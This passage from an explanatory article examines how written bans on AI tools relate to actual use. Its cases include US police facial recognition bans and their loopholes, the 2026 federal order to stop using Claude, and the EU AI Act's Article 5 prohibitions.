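# What bans and written policies reveal about actual AI use

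## The inference from a written ban to actual use

A ban, or prohibition, on AI use is a written rule in a law, order, contract or internal policy that forbids using an AI tool in a specified way. Legislatures, regulators, employers and scientific conferences have adopted such bans. Some of the best known concern police use of facial recognition, software that identifies a person by comparing a photo of their face with a database of others. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its use by police and other city departments. MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post that the city's officers then asked outside agencies to run at least five searches for them. The police department's spokesman said these requests violated the ordinance.

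People who learn that a rule bans a tool often infer that nobody covered by the rule uses it. This inference is attractive because a rule is usually short and often public, while actual use (what people and organisations do with a tool, whatever the rules say) is hard to observe. By 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, had counted 21 US cities or counties, plus the state of Vermont, that had voted to prohibit police facial recognition. Those bans are easy to list, but identifying the places where police run no face searches would require search logs, emails and case files, most of which outsiders never see.

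### The five links

Inferring actual use from a written ban requires five assumptions: the ban covers the use in question, the people subject to it know about it, they have no substitute for what it prohibits, breaking it has serious consequences, and violations would be discovered.

A ban's coverage is the set of actors, acts, tools, purposes and dates its text applies to. San Francisco's ordinance applies to the police and other city departments. According to *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019), it left companies and individuals free to use facial recognition and to share the material with police during an investigation. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the headline that nobody in the city runs face searches, even if every department obeyed the ordinance.

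People can know that a rule exists without knowing what it prohibits. *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021), The Markup's investigation of 17 local bans, reports two readings of the ban in Northampton, Massachusetts. The town's police chief, Jody Kasper, held that the department could use information that outside agencies and businesses had obtained through facial recognition. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, held that the ordinance had no exceptions and barred the police from spending any resources on the technology, including staff time. Whoever was right, officers who followed Kasper's reading were working under a looser rule than the one Marlow believed the town had passed.

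Even when everyone obeys a ban, it is weaker evidence that the activity has stopped if people can use a substitute. In six of the 17 cities, officials said that loopholes let police receive facial recognition results from someone else. Similarly, an office worker whose employer forbids one chatbot may open a different one on a phone. The organisation can then comply with its ban while the activity continues elsewhere, with the same consequences for the person in the photograph or the client whose data the worker pasted in.

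Someone who breaks a rule faces the penalty only if somebody notices, so a severe penalty with almost no chance of discovery may deter less than a mild one that follows nearly every breach. MacMillan found that San Francisco's police department faced no consequences from the city, and the department's spokesman declined to say whether it had disciplined any officer. Weak enforcement does not prove that breaches are widespread, since many people follow rules because they think they should.

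A lack of reported violations is evidence of compliance only where a violation would leave some public evidence, and facial recognition leaves very little. Investigators rarely mention it in police reports, even in places with no restriction. Police and prosecutors treat a match as a lead and do not present it in court, so prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it. The five San Francisco requests became known because the department has to file an annual report on its use of surveillance technology. A city with the same ban but no such report could have had just as many searches with no public record of them.

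If an observer were 80 percent sure of each of the five links, and the links were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 percent (0.8⁵). The chance is probably higher in real cases, since a city that audits its police is also more likely to punish them. A forbidden use can also be absent for reasons unrelated to the links, such as a police force never having had the money for the software.

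### Whether, how much, and whether lawfully

Disputes about whether a ban "works" often mix up three questions: whether any use occurs, how much occurs, and whether it is lawful.

One confirmed case is enough to show that some AI use occurs, and San Francisco has such a case. Showing that no use occurs is much harder, because an observer would have to see every place where it could go unnoticed.

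Measuring how much a prohibited use still occurs requires a non-compliance rate, which is the share of people or pieces of work under the prohibition for which the forbidden use took place. Five known requests are not enough to calculate one, because five is only a minimum and a rate also needs a denominator, here the number of investigations in which an officer might have wanted a search. The five requests could be a trivial fraction of the cases a big-city force handles, or they could be the known instances of a regular practice.

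Lawfulness depends on the text of the ban and on who interprets it, and it doesn't settle the other two questions. When Alameda, California, passed its ban, an assistant city manager testified that face recognition software could still be a resource in a crime spree involving the FBI, although the city would not be "paying for or directly seeking" it, The Markup reported. Under that interpretation, a face search could help solve an Alameda case without breaching the ban. In other cases, use is plainly unlawful but rare.

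Which question matters depends on who is asking. A resident who fears a false match cares about every search that affects her case, lawful or not. A court may care only whether officers broke the ordinance. A city council that wanted less surveillance would consider a 90% drop a success, but an overseer who had been promised zero would have to consider it a failure.

### Kinds of written restriction

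The five links differ depending on who issued the written restriction. A statute or local ordinance has public authority and usually a public text, but it applies only within its jurisdiction. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which serves police forces across the region, told The Markup that San Francisco's ban did not apply to it. A regulator's order typically names one company and follows an investigation, so it includes findings on what that company had been doing. Those findings may be more useful to an outsider than the prohibition itself.

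A vendor's terms of service bind customers by contract, but the vendor has to enforce them against the people who pay it. Clearview AI, whose face-search software uses billions of images from social media and other websites, forbids police customers to share their access with anyone outside their agency. Yet MacMillan noted that the software let customers export search results easily. In 2023 the company's chief executive told customers that it would begin to restrict that feature.

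An employer's policy binds staff, who can lose their jobs for breaking it. Outsiders may see neither the text nor any record of enforcement, though the employer often has network logs that are better than any records a city council could get. A scientific conference's reviewing rules are similar in form, but the reviewers are mostly volunteers who work on their own computers. A voluntary pledge is formally the weakest, because the organisation that makes it can usually reinterpret or withdraw it, and often nobody else has the standing to object.

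The legal force of a ban or policy is a poor guide to how well it indicates actual use. An office policy backed by software that blocks the forbidden tool on every company machine may be better evidence about use on those machines than an ordinance that nobody audits.

### The likelihood ratio

None of this makes a ban worthless as evidence. Probability theory has a standard measure of how much a piece of evidence is worth, the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is "this organisation does not use the tool" and the evidence is "it has a written ban", so that

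likelihood ratio = (probability of a ban if there is no use) ÷ (probability of a ban if there is use)

The ratio multiplies the odds of the claim:

odds after learning of the ban = odds before × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical set of 200 similar towns, police in 80 do not use face search and police in 120 do. The odds that a given town is a non-user are therefore 80:120, or 2:3, a probability of 40 percent. Bans exist in 40 of the 80 non-using towns (50 percent) and 30 of the 120 using towns (25 percent), so the likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 25 = 2. Learning that a town has a ban raises the odds of non-use from 2:3 to 4:3, a probability of 57 percent. A direct count gives the same result, since 40 of the 70 towns with a ban do not use face search.

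In this example, the ban is evidence of non-use, but it still leaves a 43 percent chance that the police in a town with a ban are running searches. The result depends on the starting odds as well as the ratio. If nearly every force used the tool, so that the odds of non-use started at 1 to 9, the same ban would raise the probability of non-use only from 10 to 18 percent. If the ratio were 1, meaning that users and non-users adopt bans equally often, the ban should not change the estimate at all.

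### Why a ban can point both ways

The ratio can also fall below 1, in which case a ban is evidence of use. Suppose councils in the same 200 towns mostly legislate after a scandal, and 48 of the 120 using towns have a ban (40 percent) but only 16 of the 80 non-using towns do (20 percent). The ratio is one half, and learning of a ban lowers the probability of non-use from 40 to 25 percent. This can happen even if every ban discourages some use, as long as the towns that adopt bans are mainly ones that already had a lot of use and enough of it continues.

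Legislators seldom ban things that nobody does or is likely to do, so a ban is nearly always some evidence of past or expected use. San Francisco's police ran a facial recognition trial between 2013 and 2017 but were not using the technology when the city's ban passed, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. Mehrotra described the city as "getting ahead of the problem" and found little local opposition. That looks partly like a selection effect, meaning a difference in use that exists because those who adopt or accept a ban already differed from the rest. A police force most readily gives up tools it is not using. A ban that changed nothing can still be a good indication that a city's police do not use the tool, but it does not show that the same text would stop a force that relies on the software every day.

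By contrast, San Francisco tightened its controls on Flock's licence-plate cameras in September 2026 after an investigation by its Human Rights Commission found gaps in oversight (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation*). Similar laws were already in force and had failed to prevent questionable searches, according to Sturm (2026), in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’*. The new rules alone might look like a sign of restraint, but someone who knew this history would raise their estimate of past misuse, and could still reasonably expect less of it in future. Claims therefore have to state the date they refer to.

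The privacy advocate's word in that headline, "performative", suggests that people may also write some rules mainly for show. Scholars of law and organisations have made versions of this argument for more than a century.

The American jurist Roscoe Pound gave the gap between written rules and practice a lasting name in his 1910 article "Law in Books and Law in Action". *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique* is Decoux's French translation of the article, with an introduction. Pound distinguished the rules that supposedly govern people's dealings from those that actually do. Most of his examples come from the courts, but the one closest to a modern ban concerns the police. The textbooks of the day protected suspects from interrogation before trial, yet officers routinely questioned them harshly and sometimes brutally. Rich suspects with lawyers did receive the protection the textbooks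 described. Pound also remarked that legislators pass some statutes to please voters, without intending them to be applied, though he blamed the gap more on outdated legal thinking.

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why an organisation might keep such a rule for decades. Formal rules bring legitimacy, and legitimacy brings money and protection, whether or not the rules shape daily work. For example, a building's owner needs No Smoking signs, "regardless of their enforcement", to avoid charges of negligence. Where rules get in the way of the work, organisations tend to let practice depart from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They did not consider this fraudulent, since staff may still be working in good faith. They argued that accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies also avoid inspection and take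 an organisation's formal credentials at face value, because that makes for a steadier relationship than checking. The paper is theoretical and leaves its propositions for others to test. Still, if most employers come to need an AI policy to avoid charges of negligence, users and non-users will adopt one about equally often, and the likelihood ratio will move towards 1.

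## What the text of a ban covers and leaves open

Coverage is the easiest of the five links for an outsider to check, because the evidence is the text of the ban itself, but few people read it. News reports shorten a ban to "the city has banned facial recognition". Readers who take that literally mistake uses the text doesn't cover for breaches, and they feel reassured about activities that are still legal.

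Five questions catch most of these mistakes:

1. Whom does the ban bind? Most local bans in the US bind only the city's own departments and staff. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 and included private businesses open to the public, such as restaurants, as The Markup reported.
2. Which acts does it forbid? Buying a system, possessing it, running a search and receiving someone else's results are separate acts. The word "use" may or may not include the last of them, which later became a matter of dispute in New Orleans.
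3. Which tools does it cover? The answer is usually in the definitions.
4. For what purposes? Exceptions for emergencies, serious crimes or outside evidence can be wider than the ban's title suggests.
5. From what date? A ban may start late, include a phase-out or lose its force when a court suspends it.

### Outside results in Massachusetts

Several Massachusetts cities banned government use of facial recognition between mid-2019 and mid-2020, but the wording of their bans differed noticeably. Northampton's *An Ordinance Prohibiting the Use of Face Surveillance Systems* (2019) has one operative sentence, under which no city official may "expend any city resources to obtain, retain, access, or use" a face surveillance system, meaning software or other technology that helps identify people from their faces. The ban applies to the city's officials and employees, has no exceptions and took effect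 immediately. It does not mention information that someone else has obtained from such a system.

The disagreement between the city's police chief, Jody Kasper, and the ACLU's Chad Marlow comes from that omission. Marlow's reading is stronger for results that officers request than for results that arrive unasked. An officer who sends a photo to another agency for a face search is spending paid working time to get the benefit of that agency's system. But an officer who opens an email in which a shop names a suspect has not obtained or used the shop's software, which supports Kasper's reading.

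Other councils dealt with information explicitly. Somerville City Council's *Banning the usage of facial technology surveillance in Somerville* (2019) forbids officials to obtain or use a face surveillance system or "any information obtained" from one. It also binds contractors and vendors acting for the city, and lets people affected by an official's violation sue for at least $1,000. Northampton's ordinance has no enforcement provisions. Northampton's council may have left information out on purpose, since wording like Somerville's was available, but another city's drafting is weak evidence of what a council meant.

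Boston's ban of June 2020 also covers information from face surveillance, with an exception. The first draft let officials use evidence about a specific crime even if it might have come from a face surveillance system. Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) records that a committee narrowed this to evidence "not generated by or at the request of Boston or any Boston official". A Boston detective may therefore use a match that another police force sends on its own initiative, but may not ask for one.

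Some requests are harder to classify. Mike Sena, who ran the regional intelligence centre that serves San Francisco's police, told The Markup that it ran face searches whenever it received an identification request. If a Boston detective sent a similar centre a photo and asked only whether anyone knew the man, she would be requesting an identification without mentioning facial recognition. The ordinance does not define "request", so lawyers could argue either way about whether she had requested a face search.

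Boston's police department told the committee that it did not use facial recognition because the technology was unreliable, but that it wanted to keep BriefCam, a program that summarises video and recognises objects. BriefCam could also recognise faces, but the police explained that their licence let them switch that feature off. The ordinance forbids officials even to possess software that "performs face surveillance", and it is debatable whether a program does so when the feature is off. The exception for redaction software makes this harder to settle, because it applies only to software without "the capability" of face surveillance. Finding BriefCam on the department's computers would therefore not prove a breach.

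The ban in Easthampton, a small city next to Northampton, has an exception for "using evidence from a law enforcement agency outside Easthampton" in the investigation of a specific crime. Thomas Peake, a councillor who co-sponsored the ban, told the Daily Hampshire Gazette that he did not want the city to be the one community that refused to help in a nationwide manhunt. He also said the city had never used the technology. A police spokesman later told The Markup that officers could use facial recognition evidence from other law enforcement agencies but not from businesses, which matches the text. Unlike Boston's exception, Easthampton's does not depend on who asked for the search.

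The councils in Boston and Easthampton deliberately wrote exceptions into their bans. The Markup includes both cities in its list of six places with loopholes, but that word suggests an oversight that the police discovered later. Pittsburgh's council also deliberately exempted technology that another government body operates. Council member Ricky Burgess voted for the Pittsburgh ban under protest and told the meeting, "This does not stop facial recognition."

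Those statements to The Markup date from early 2021. The state's first limits on police facial recognition took effect that July, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts (2023). Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 220*, police may perform or request a face search only through a written request to the registrar of motor vehicles, the state police or the FBI. They need a court order, unless they are identifying a dead person or facing an emergency. They may still receive evidence from someone else's system if no public official "knowingly solicited" it in violation of those rules. A Northampton officer who asks a shop to run a face search today would therefore break state law, whatever the city's ordinance means, but could still read a match that the shop sent unasked.

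### The order to stop using Claude

On Friday 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. US forces attacked Iran that weekend. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reported that the military had used Claude in the attack and was still using it, "despite a government-wide ban".

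The president issued the order in a post on his social network, Truth Social. It bound every federal agency and covered all use of Anthropic's technology for any purpose, so on the first four questions the ban was about as wide as a ban can be. The dates were more complicated. Agencies had to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use", but there would also be a "Six Month phase out period for Agencies like the Department of War", in the wording that WFMD, a Maryland radio station, reported. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

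Journalists differed over which agencies the six-month period applied to. Fortune (2026) described it as applying to the Pentagon, while Defense One (2026) took it to cover civilian agencies too. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that agencies had begun removing Anthropic's products and that it was unclear how broadly the order would apply. Under all of these readings, the Pentagon had six months, so its use of Claude that weekend did not breach the order.

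The phrase "despite the ban" was true of the order's first sentence but misleading about the order as a whole. The phase-out sentence does not limit agencies to existing tasks. Phasing something out usually means using it less and less, so use in a new war arguably doesn't qualify, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's own announcement also suggests that service would continue. He forbade military contractors to do business with Anthropic "effective immediately", as quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). But he gave Anthropic six months to hand its AI services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The military therefore had the longest deadline, while contractors had the strictest.

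There is good evidence that the military used Claude in Iran, but little detail about how. The Wall Street Journal first reported the use, and CBS confirmed it with two unnamed sources. On the record, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CBS only that the department used Claude for tasks such as synthesising documents and making logistics more efficient. In mid-March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) cited Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran operations. Claude's contribution to the first strikes is still unconfirmed. The Pentagon had not said how it was using the model, and "used in the attack" could mean anything from selecting targets to summarising reports.

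The rules then changed several times. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That set a deadline of 2 September. Meanwhile Anthropic sued in two courts. In one case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* barred the defendant agencies from "implementing, applying, or enforcing" the February directive while the case continued. As long as that injunction applied, those agencies had no duty under the directive to give up Claude, although anyone could still find the president's post online and quote it as the current rule.

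The second case concerned a separate Pentagon decision under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that decision, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Michael had already told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, with the rest due to move by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that the military's Maven system, which Palantir supplies, had switched "months ago".

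On those figures, about a tenth of the work was still running on Anthropic's models eight days after the 180-day limit. Unless the department had extended the deadline or granted exemptions, that is closer to a breach than anything known about the Iran strikes. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools. Soon afterwards Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said "It's already been replaced" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael and Sankar both had reasons to present the change as complete and painless, but they were well placed to know.

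People in government could still use Claude even if it were completely removed from military systems. One unnamed US official told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and got as much work done in 20 minutes at home as in four hours on government systems. The official may have meant private work. If it was government work, it is arguable whether the order, which refers to agencies, covers a personal subscription.

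### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, lists its prohibited practices in Article 5. One of them, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, is using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The best-known example is live facial recognition, which matches faces in running camera footage against a watch list. People sometimes summarise this prohibition as a European ban on facial recognition, which is broader than the text.

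Nearly every word of that text narrows the ban. It forbids only the use of such systems, whereas neighbouring prohibitions in Article 5 also forbid selling the systems they cover or putting them into service. It applies to law enforcement, so a supermarket that scans its customers' faces for its own purposes is subject to other rules, chiefly data protection law. "Real-time" excludes searches of material recorded earlier. Recital 17, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, says this "post" identification happens "only after a significant delay". Police cannot use "minor delays" to escape the ban, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The Act does not define a significant delay in minutes or hours.

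The exceptions allow police to use real-time identification where it is "strictly necessary" to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as trafficking, to act against a threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate or identify suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Critics writing on Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, argue that these exceptions are vague and will cause problems in practice.

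A member state has to pass its own law before its police can rely on an exception, so the same article can amount to a total ban in one country and a licensing system in another. Where national law allows the use, police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case, they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they have to stop at once and delete the data, under DATUREX's text of Recital 35. Police could therefore follow the procedure and still carry out a search that is never approved. *Recital 33* preserves police powers to carry out ordinary identity checks, without prior authorisation under the Act, on a person who refuses to give a name or cannot do so.

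A separate clause covers scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. It prohibits AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage", as quoted in *Prohibited AI Practices*. The clause bans both selling and using such systems, with no exception for police. However, it is aimed at building the database. An officer who searches a finished database is using the product of scraping, but it takes a further argument to show that the officer is also using a system that creates or expands the database.

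The prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on them two days later. Authorities could enforce the prohibitions from 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans began, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The lack of announced actions is weak evidence of compliance, because the enforcement powers were only about six months old and many national bodies shared them.

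French law bans facial recognition in one setting and permits it in another. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Olympic Games allowed a trial of cameras whose software flags events such as crowd surges or abandoned bags, but it bars that software from processing biometric data or using facial recognition. A separate provision of the Code of Criminal Procedure lets police run facial recognition searches on the photographs in their national criminal records file, the *traitement d'antécédents judiciaires*. In April 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected a challenge to that power. Someone who read only the Olympic law could wrongly conclude that French police do not identify people from pictures.

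### Breaches, gaps and transition periods

Reports that people are using a tool "despite a ban" can describe three situations, which call for different conclusions about actual use.

A breach is use that the text of a ban forbids at the time. A confirmed breach shows that somebody either wanted the tool enough to break the rule or did not understand the rule.

A gap in coverage is use that the text of a ban does not cover. People have less reason to hide this use than a breach, so asking them about it, as The Markup did, may be enough to learn about it. A gap can leave much of the original use in place. Suppose a town's police run 60 face searches a year on their own software and receive 40 results from other agencies. The town then bans the software but not outside results. If officers obey but send half of their former searches to those agencies, the total falls from 100 to 70, with a non-compliance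 rate of zero.

During a transition period, some or all of the people bound by an announced ban may lawfully keep using the product for a while. Officials have little reason to grant six months to stop using a product that nobody uses, so a phase-out is strong evidence of use on the day the ban appears. It is much weaker evidence of use on the day after the deadline, when continued use depends on whether the replacement arrived on time. The last tenth of the Pentagon's classified work was still in transition on 2 September 2026. Unless somebody had signed an extension, using the software for that work was a breach by the next morning.

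## How police kept using facial recognition under local bans

Police in several US cities kept receiving facial recognition results after their cities banned or restricted the technology. Officers in San Francisco and Austin asked other forces to run searches for them, and officers in New Orleans received alerts from a private camera network. Milwaukee's police department says it stopped searching when it banned the technology in February 2026, but prosecutors there are still pursuing cases in which investigators used it before the ban.

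### San Francisco

Two officers made all five facial recognition requests that San Francisco's police reported to the city's board of supervisors. According to MacMillan, they asked a fusion centre, an office where state and local forces pool information, to help identify suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases in 2020 and 2021. One of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City about a stabbing suspect. None of the searches returned a match. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reported that by July 2024 the police had admitted to six violations and blamed most of them on two officers. At least one other officer had therefore probably broken the ban too.

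The department says these officers acted without authorisation. The small number of people involved supports that account, but the department compiled the list of five itself, and the list includes only explicit requests. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told MacMillan that he had seen evidence of a more common method, in which officers sent other forces "be on the lookout" fliers with a suspect's picture, and those forces might run the picture through their own software and reply with a name. The police spokesman, Evan Sernoffsky, called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory" and denied that officers routinely did it.

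Police have ordinary reasons to circulate such fliers, so an outsider who found one could not tell whether the sender was hoping for a face search. The annual report would also have no request to list. In September 2020 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that the city's police had charged a man with illegally firing a gun after the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center supplied a lead from a face search. The police told the newspaper that they had not asked for the search and had identified the man by other means. Mike Sena, the centre's director, told MacMillan that his analysts send out a lead whenever they get a hit. If the police and the centre both described the case accurately, San Francisco's police received a match that no officer had requested.

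Secure Justice, a nonprofit that monitors police surveillance, sued the city in July 2024. Its director, Brian Hofer, had helped draft the 2019 ordinance and had given MacMillan the police's list of searches. According to the local radio station KALW (2024), the suit alleges that officers' emails show further use of facial recognition through neighbouring agencies and that the police left several instances out of their annual reports. It also accuses the police of withholding 42 written policies on surveillance equipment. Hofer said there had been at least 60 violations, but that figure covers the whole surveillance ordinance, not just face searches.

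The case was ongoing in autumn 2025, according to The Voice of San Francisco, so the additional searches were still allegations. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) explains that under the ordinance, a private group must first notify the city and can sue only if the city fails to correct the violation within 30 days. Hofer said the police had ignored all his letters. It is not obvious how a department would correct a past search, except by discarding the result or disciplining the officer.

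In September 2025 Matt Dorsey, a member of the board of supervisors, and two colleagues introduced a bill that could weaken enforcement by stopping courts from awarding legal fees to people who win such cases. Dorsey said the fees encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits". A court did throw out an earlier suit over police use of a business district's cameras during the 2020 protests, and the advocacy groups behind it lost their appeal. But without the prospect of fees, fewer groups could afford to sue. The city attorney could act on violations instead, but also represents the police.

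### Austin

The evidence from Austin is more direct, because MacMillan obtained emails between the forces through public records requests and from unnamed sources. The city council banned facial recognition in June 2020 in a resolution that also covers "information obtained" from the technology. As with Somerville's ordinance, the ban therefore applies even when an officer has someone else run the search. An exception for imminent threats or danger requires the city manager's approval.

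After the ban took effect, Austin officers discovered that the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, had access to Clearview AI. Between May 2022 and January 2024, they explicitly asked Leander for a face search by email at least six times. Leander also sent them results in at least seven other cases where it is unclear whether anyone in Austin had asked. Whether an officer had asked could decide if there was a breach under Boston's rule, but under Austin's wording an officer who used the result would have breached the ban either way, unless the exception applied.

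One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin police recommended him to each other. A detective who wrote to him in December 2022 mentioned a referral from the robbery unit. These recommendations suggest that the practice was more widespread in Austin than in San Francisco, according to San Francisco's official account. The Leander officer appears to have pasted images into emails several times, even after Clearview announced that it would restrict exports. It is debatable whether emailing results broke the company's rule against sharing access.

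Some of these searches led to criminal charges. An Austin officer replied "That's him!" to one set of photos, and the man in them was later charged with aggravated assault. Another search, in August 2023, identified a 20-year-old as a suspect in the armed robbery of a shop. He told MacMillan that he was innocent and asked why the police did not have to follow the law. Prosecutors said he had the same hand tattoo as the robber and had worn the same clothes in a video on social media. Both men were awaiting trial in May 2024.

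A police spokeswoman said that neither the department nor city officials had ever authorised these uses, and that the department had begun investigating. The city said it had not known about the complaint, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. In February 2026 the council's agenda included the City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), a resolution directing the city manager to draft an ordinance regulating surveillance technology. One of its stated aims is a consistent process for disclosing how the city will use such tools.

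### A private camera network in New Orleans

New Orleans officials denied for years that the city used facial recognition. The city rejected a request for records of its use by saying that the police department did not use it. The ACLU of Louisiana later obtained nearly 50 pages of emails in which city officers asked the state police to run face searches, according to The Lens' *City releases dozens of pages of emails on police use*.

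The city council banned facial recognition in 2020 but loosened the rule in 2022 after Mayor LaToya Cantrell asked it to reverse the ban. The new ordinance allowed police to use the technology only for specific violent crimes, with oversight by trained examiners at a state facility, according to The Marshall Project (2025). The ordinance still prohibited its use as a "surveillance tool". In *Project Dystopia*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Agaro (2025) concluded that the ordinance did not allow live facial recognition.

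In the same year Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, added live facial recognition to its camera network. Businesses and residents host more than 5,000 of its cameras, and about 200 of them can match faces. The software compares passers-by with "hot lists" of about 250 people and alerts the nonprofit's staff to a match, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*. On busy days the software finds hundreds of matches. Some people on the lists are wanted by state, federal or local agencies, and Lagarde is tracking others on his own initiative.

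Individual police officers could download an app that sent alerts with a matched person's location to their phones. Lagarde told Axios, in *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025), that Project NOLA had no formal contract with the city. A Washington Post investigation published in May 2025 found that New Orleans police had used the network to find wanted people since at least 2023. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (2026), Stanley writes for the national ACLU that the network played a role in dozens of arrests. A more precise total would be hard to check because the department reportedly kept no records of the alerts, as the ACLU noted when the story broke.

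Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025. She said that a captain had raised concerns and that she wanted to be sure the department was "clearly within the law". The pause came about two months after the Post began requesting records about the alerts, according to Newser. The captain's concerns and the newspaper's requests may both have influenced her, but the timing makes it harder to attribute the pause to the ordinance alone.

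The police kept benefiting from the network during the pause. Ten inmates escaped from the city's jail on 16 May, about a month after it began. State police sent the inmates' details to Project NOLA, whose cameras found two of them in less than ten minutes, and Kirkpatrick said her department had used the technology to identify one. In December, Lagarde said he was still sending the department "unsolicited" tips about people he knew it was looking for. He also continued to run searches for state and federal agencies, which the city's pause did not cover.

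Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer and privacy researcher, used records requests to obtain emails suggesting that officers also made active requests. Stanley reports that in November 2025, seven months after the pause began, officers were still sending Lagarde photos so that he could locate suspects. One officer asked for video of a robbery suspect from before the robbery. On 5 November Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account and that he expected to "switch PN back on to the NOPD" soon, meaning Project NOLA and the police department. His plan to switch it back on implies that the pause was still in force, but the reactivated account suggests that at least one detective had regained access.

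Wollenweber told Stanley that the department had never ordered officers to stop using the system. He had received no records from after November, and Stanley acknowledges that he is inferring that the practice was continuing in April 2026. The inference is reasonable because the requests had continued despite the pause. But both men are campaigning against the system, and a full set of records could show that the requests stopped that winter or that they were more common than the emails suggest.

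### What counts as "use"

Wollenweber filed complaints against the officers who had sent photos to Project NOLA. The police department dismissed the complaints, saying that a request to the nonprofit was not a "use" of facial recognition.

This reading is strange in ordinary language. A doctor who sends a blood sample to an outside laboratory has used a blood test, even though someone else operated the machine. The department does have an argument from the ordinance's structure, because its guidelines are written for searches done by police, as The Marshall Project observed. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that live facial recognition from a third party violated the ordinance, but that the city lacked a "clearer prohibition" on police use of the nonprofit's system.

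Kirkpatrick's decision fits poorly with the narrow reading. She suspended the alerts after concluding that they probably violated the ordinance, according to Biometric Update. Officers received those alerts without asking for a particular search. If receiving a match can violate the ordinance, then presumably sending someone a photo and asking for a match can too.

The definition also changes what the department's public statements mean. Wollenweber (2025) complained in *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* that the department says it has no records of using facial recognition. If a request to Project NOLA does not count as a use, that statement could be true however many photos officers send, so it is almost no evidence of whether they send any.

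Kirkpatrick asked the council to loosen the rules, and a proposed ordinance would have explicitly allowed police to use live facial recognition to find wanted people, missing people and suspects in violent crimes. According to Biometric Update, it also called for quarterly reports to the council. Supporters pointed to the jail escape and the 1 January 2025 attack on Bourbon Street. Opponents objected to putting everyone on the street under surveillance. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported in September that the council had postponed its decision, and by December the proposal had failed to advance.

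The 2022 restrictions therefore stayed in place, and there were still no regular reports on Project NOLA. The public might have learned more about police use under the permissive ordinance than it did under the restrictive one. The network was still running in August 2026, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, but that does not show whether city officers were still sending it photos.

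### Milwaukee and the cases a ban leaves behind

Milwaukee's police used facial recognition for years with no ban or written policy in place. In April 2025 the department acknowledged that it had been getting search results through other agencies' licences for two to three years, according to the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. It was also considering a deal with Biometrica, a data company that offered access to face-search software in exchange for 2.5 million jail and booking photos. The department began drafting a policy after residents objected.

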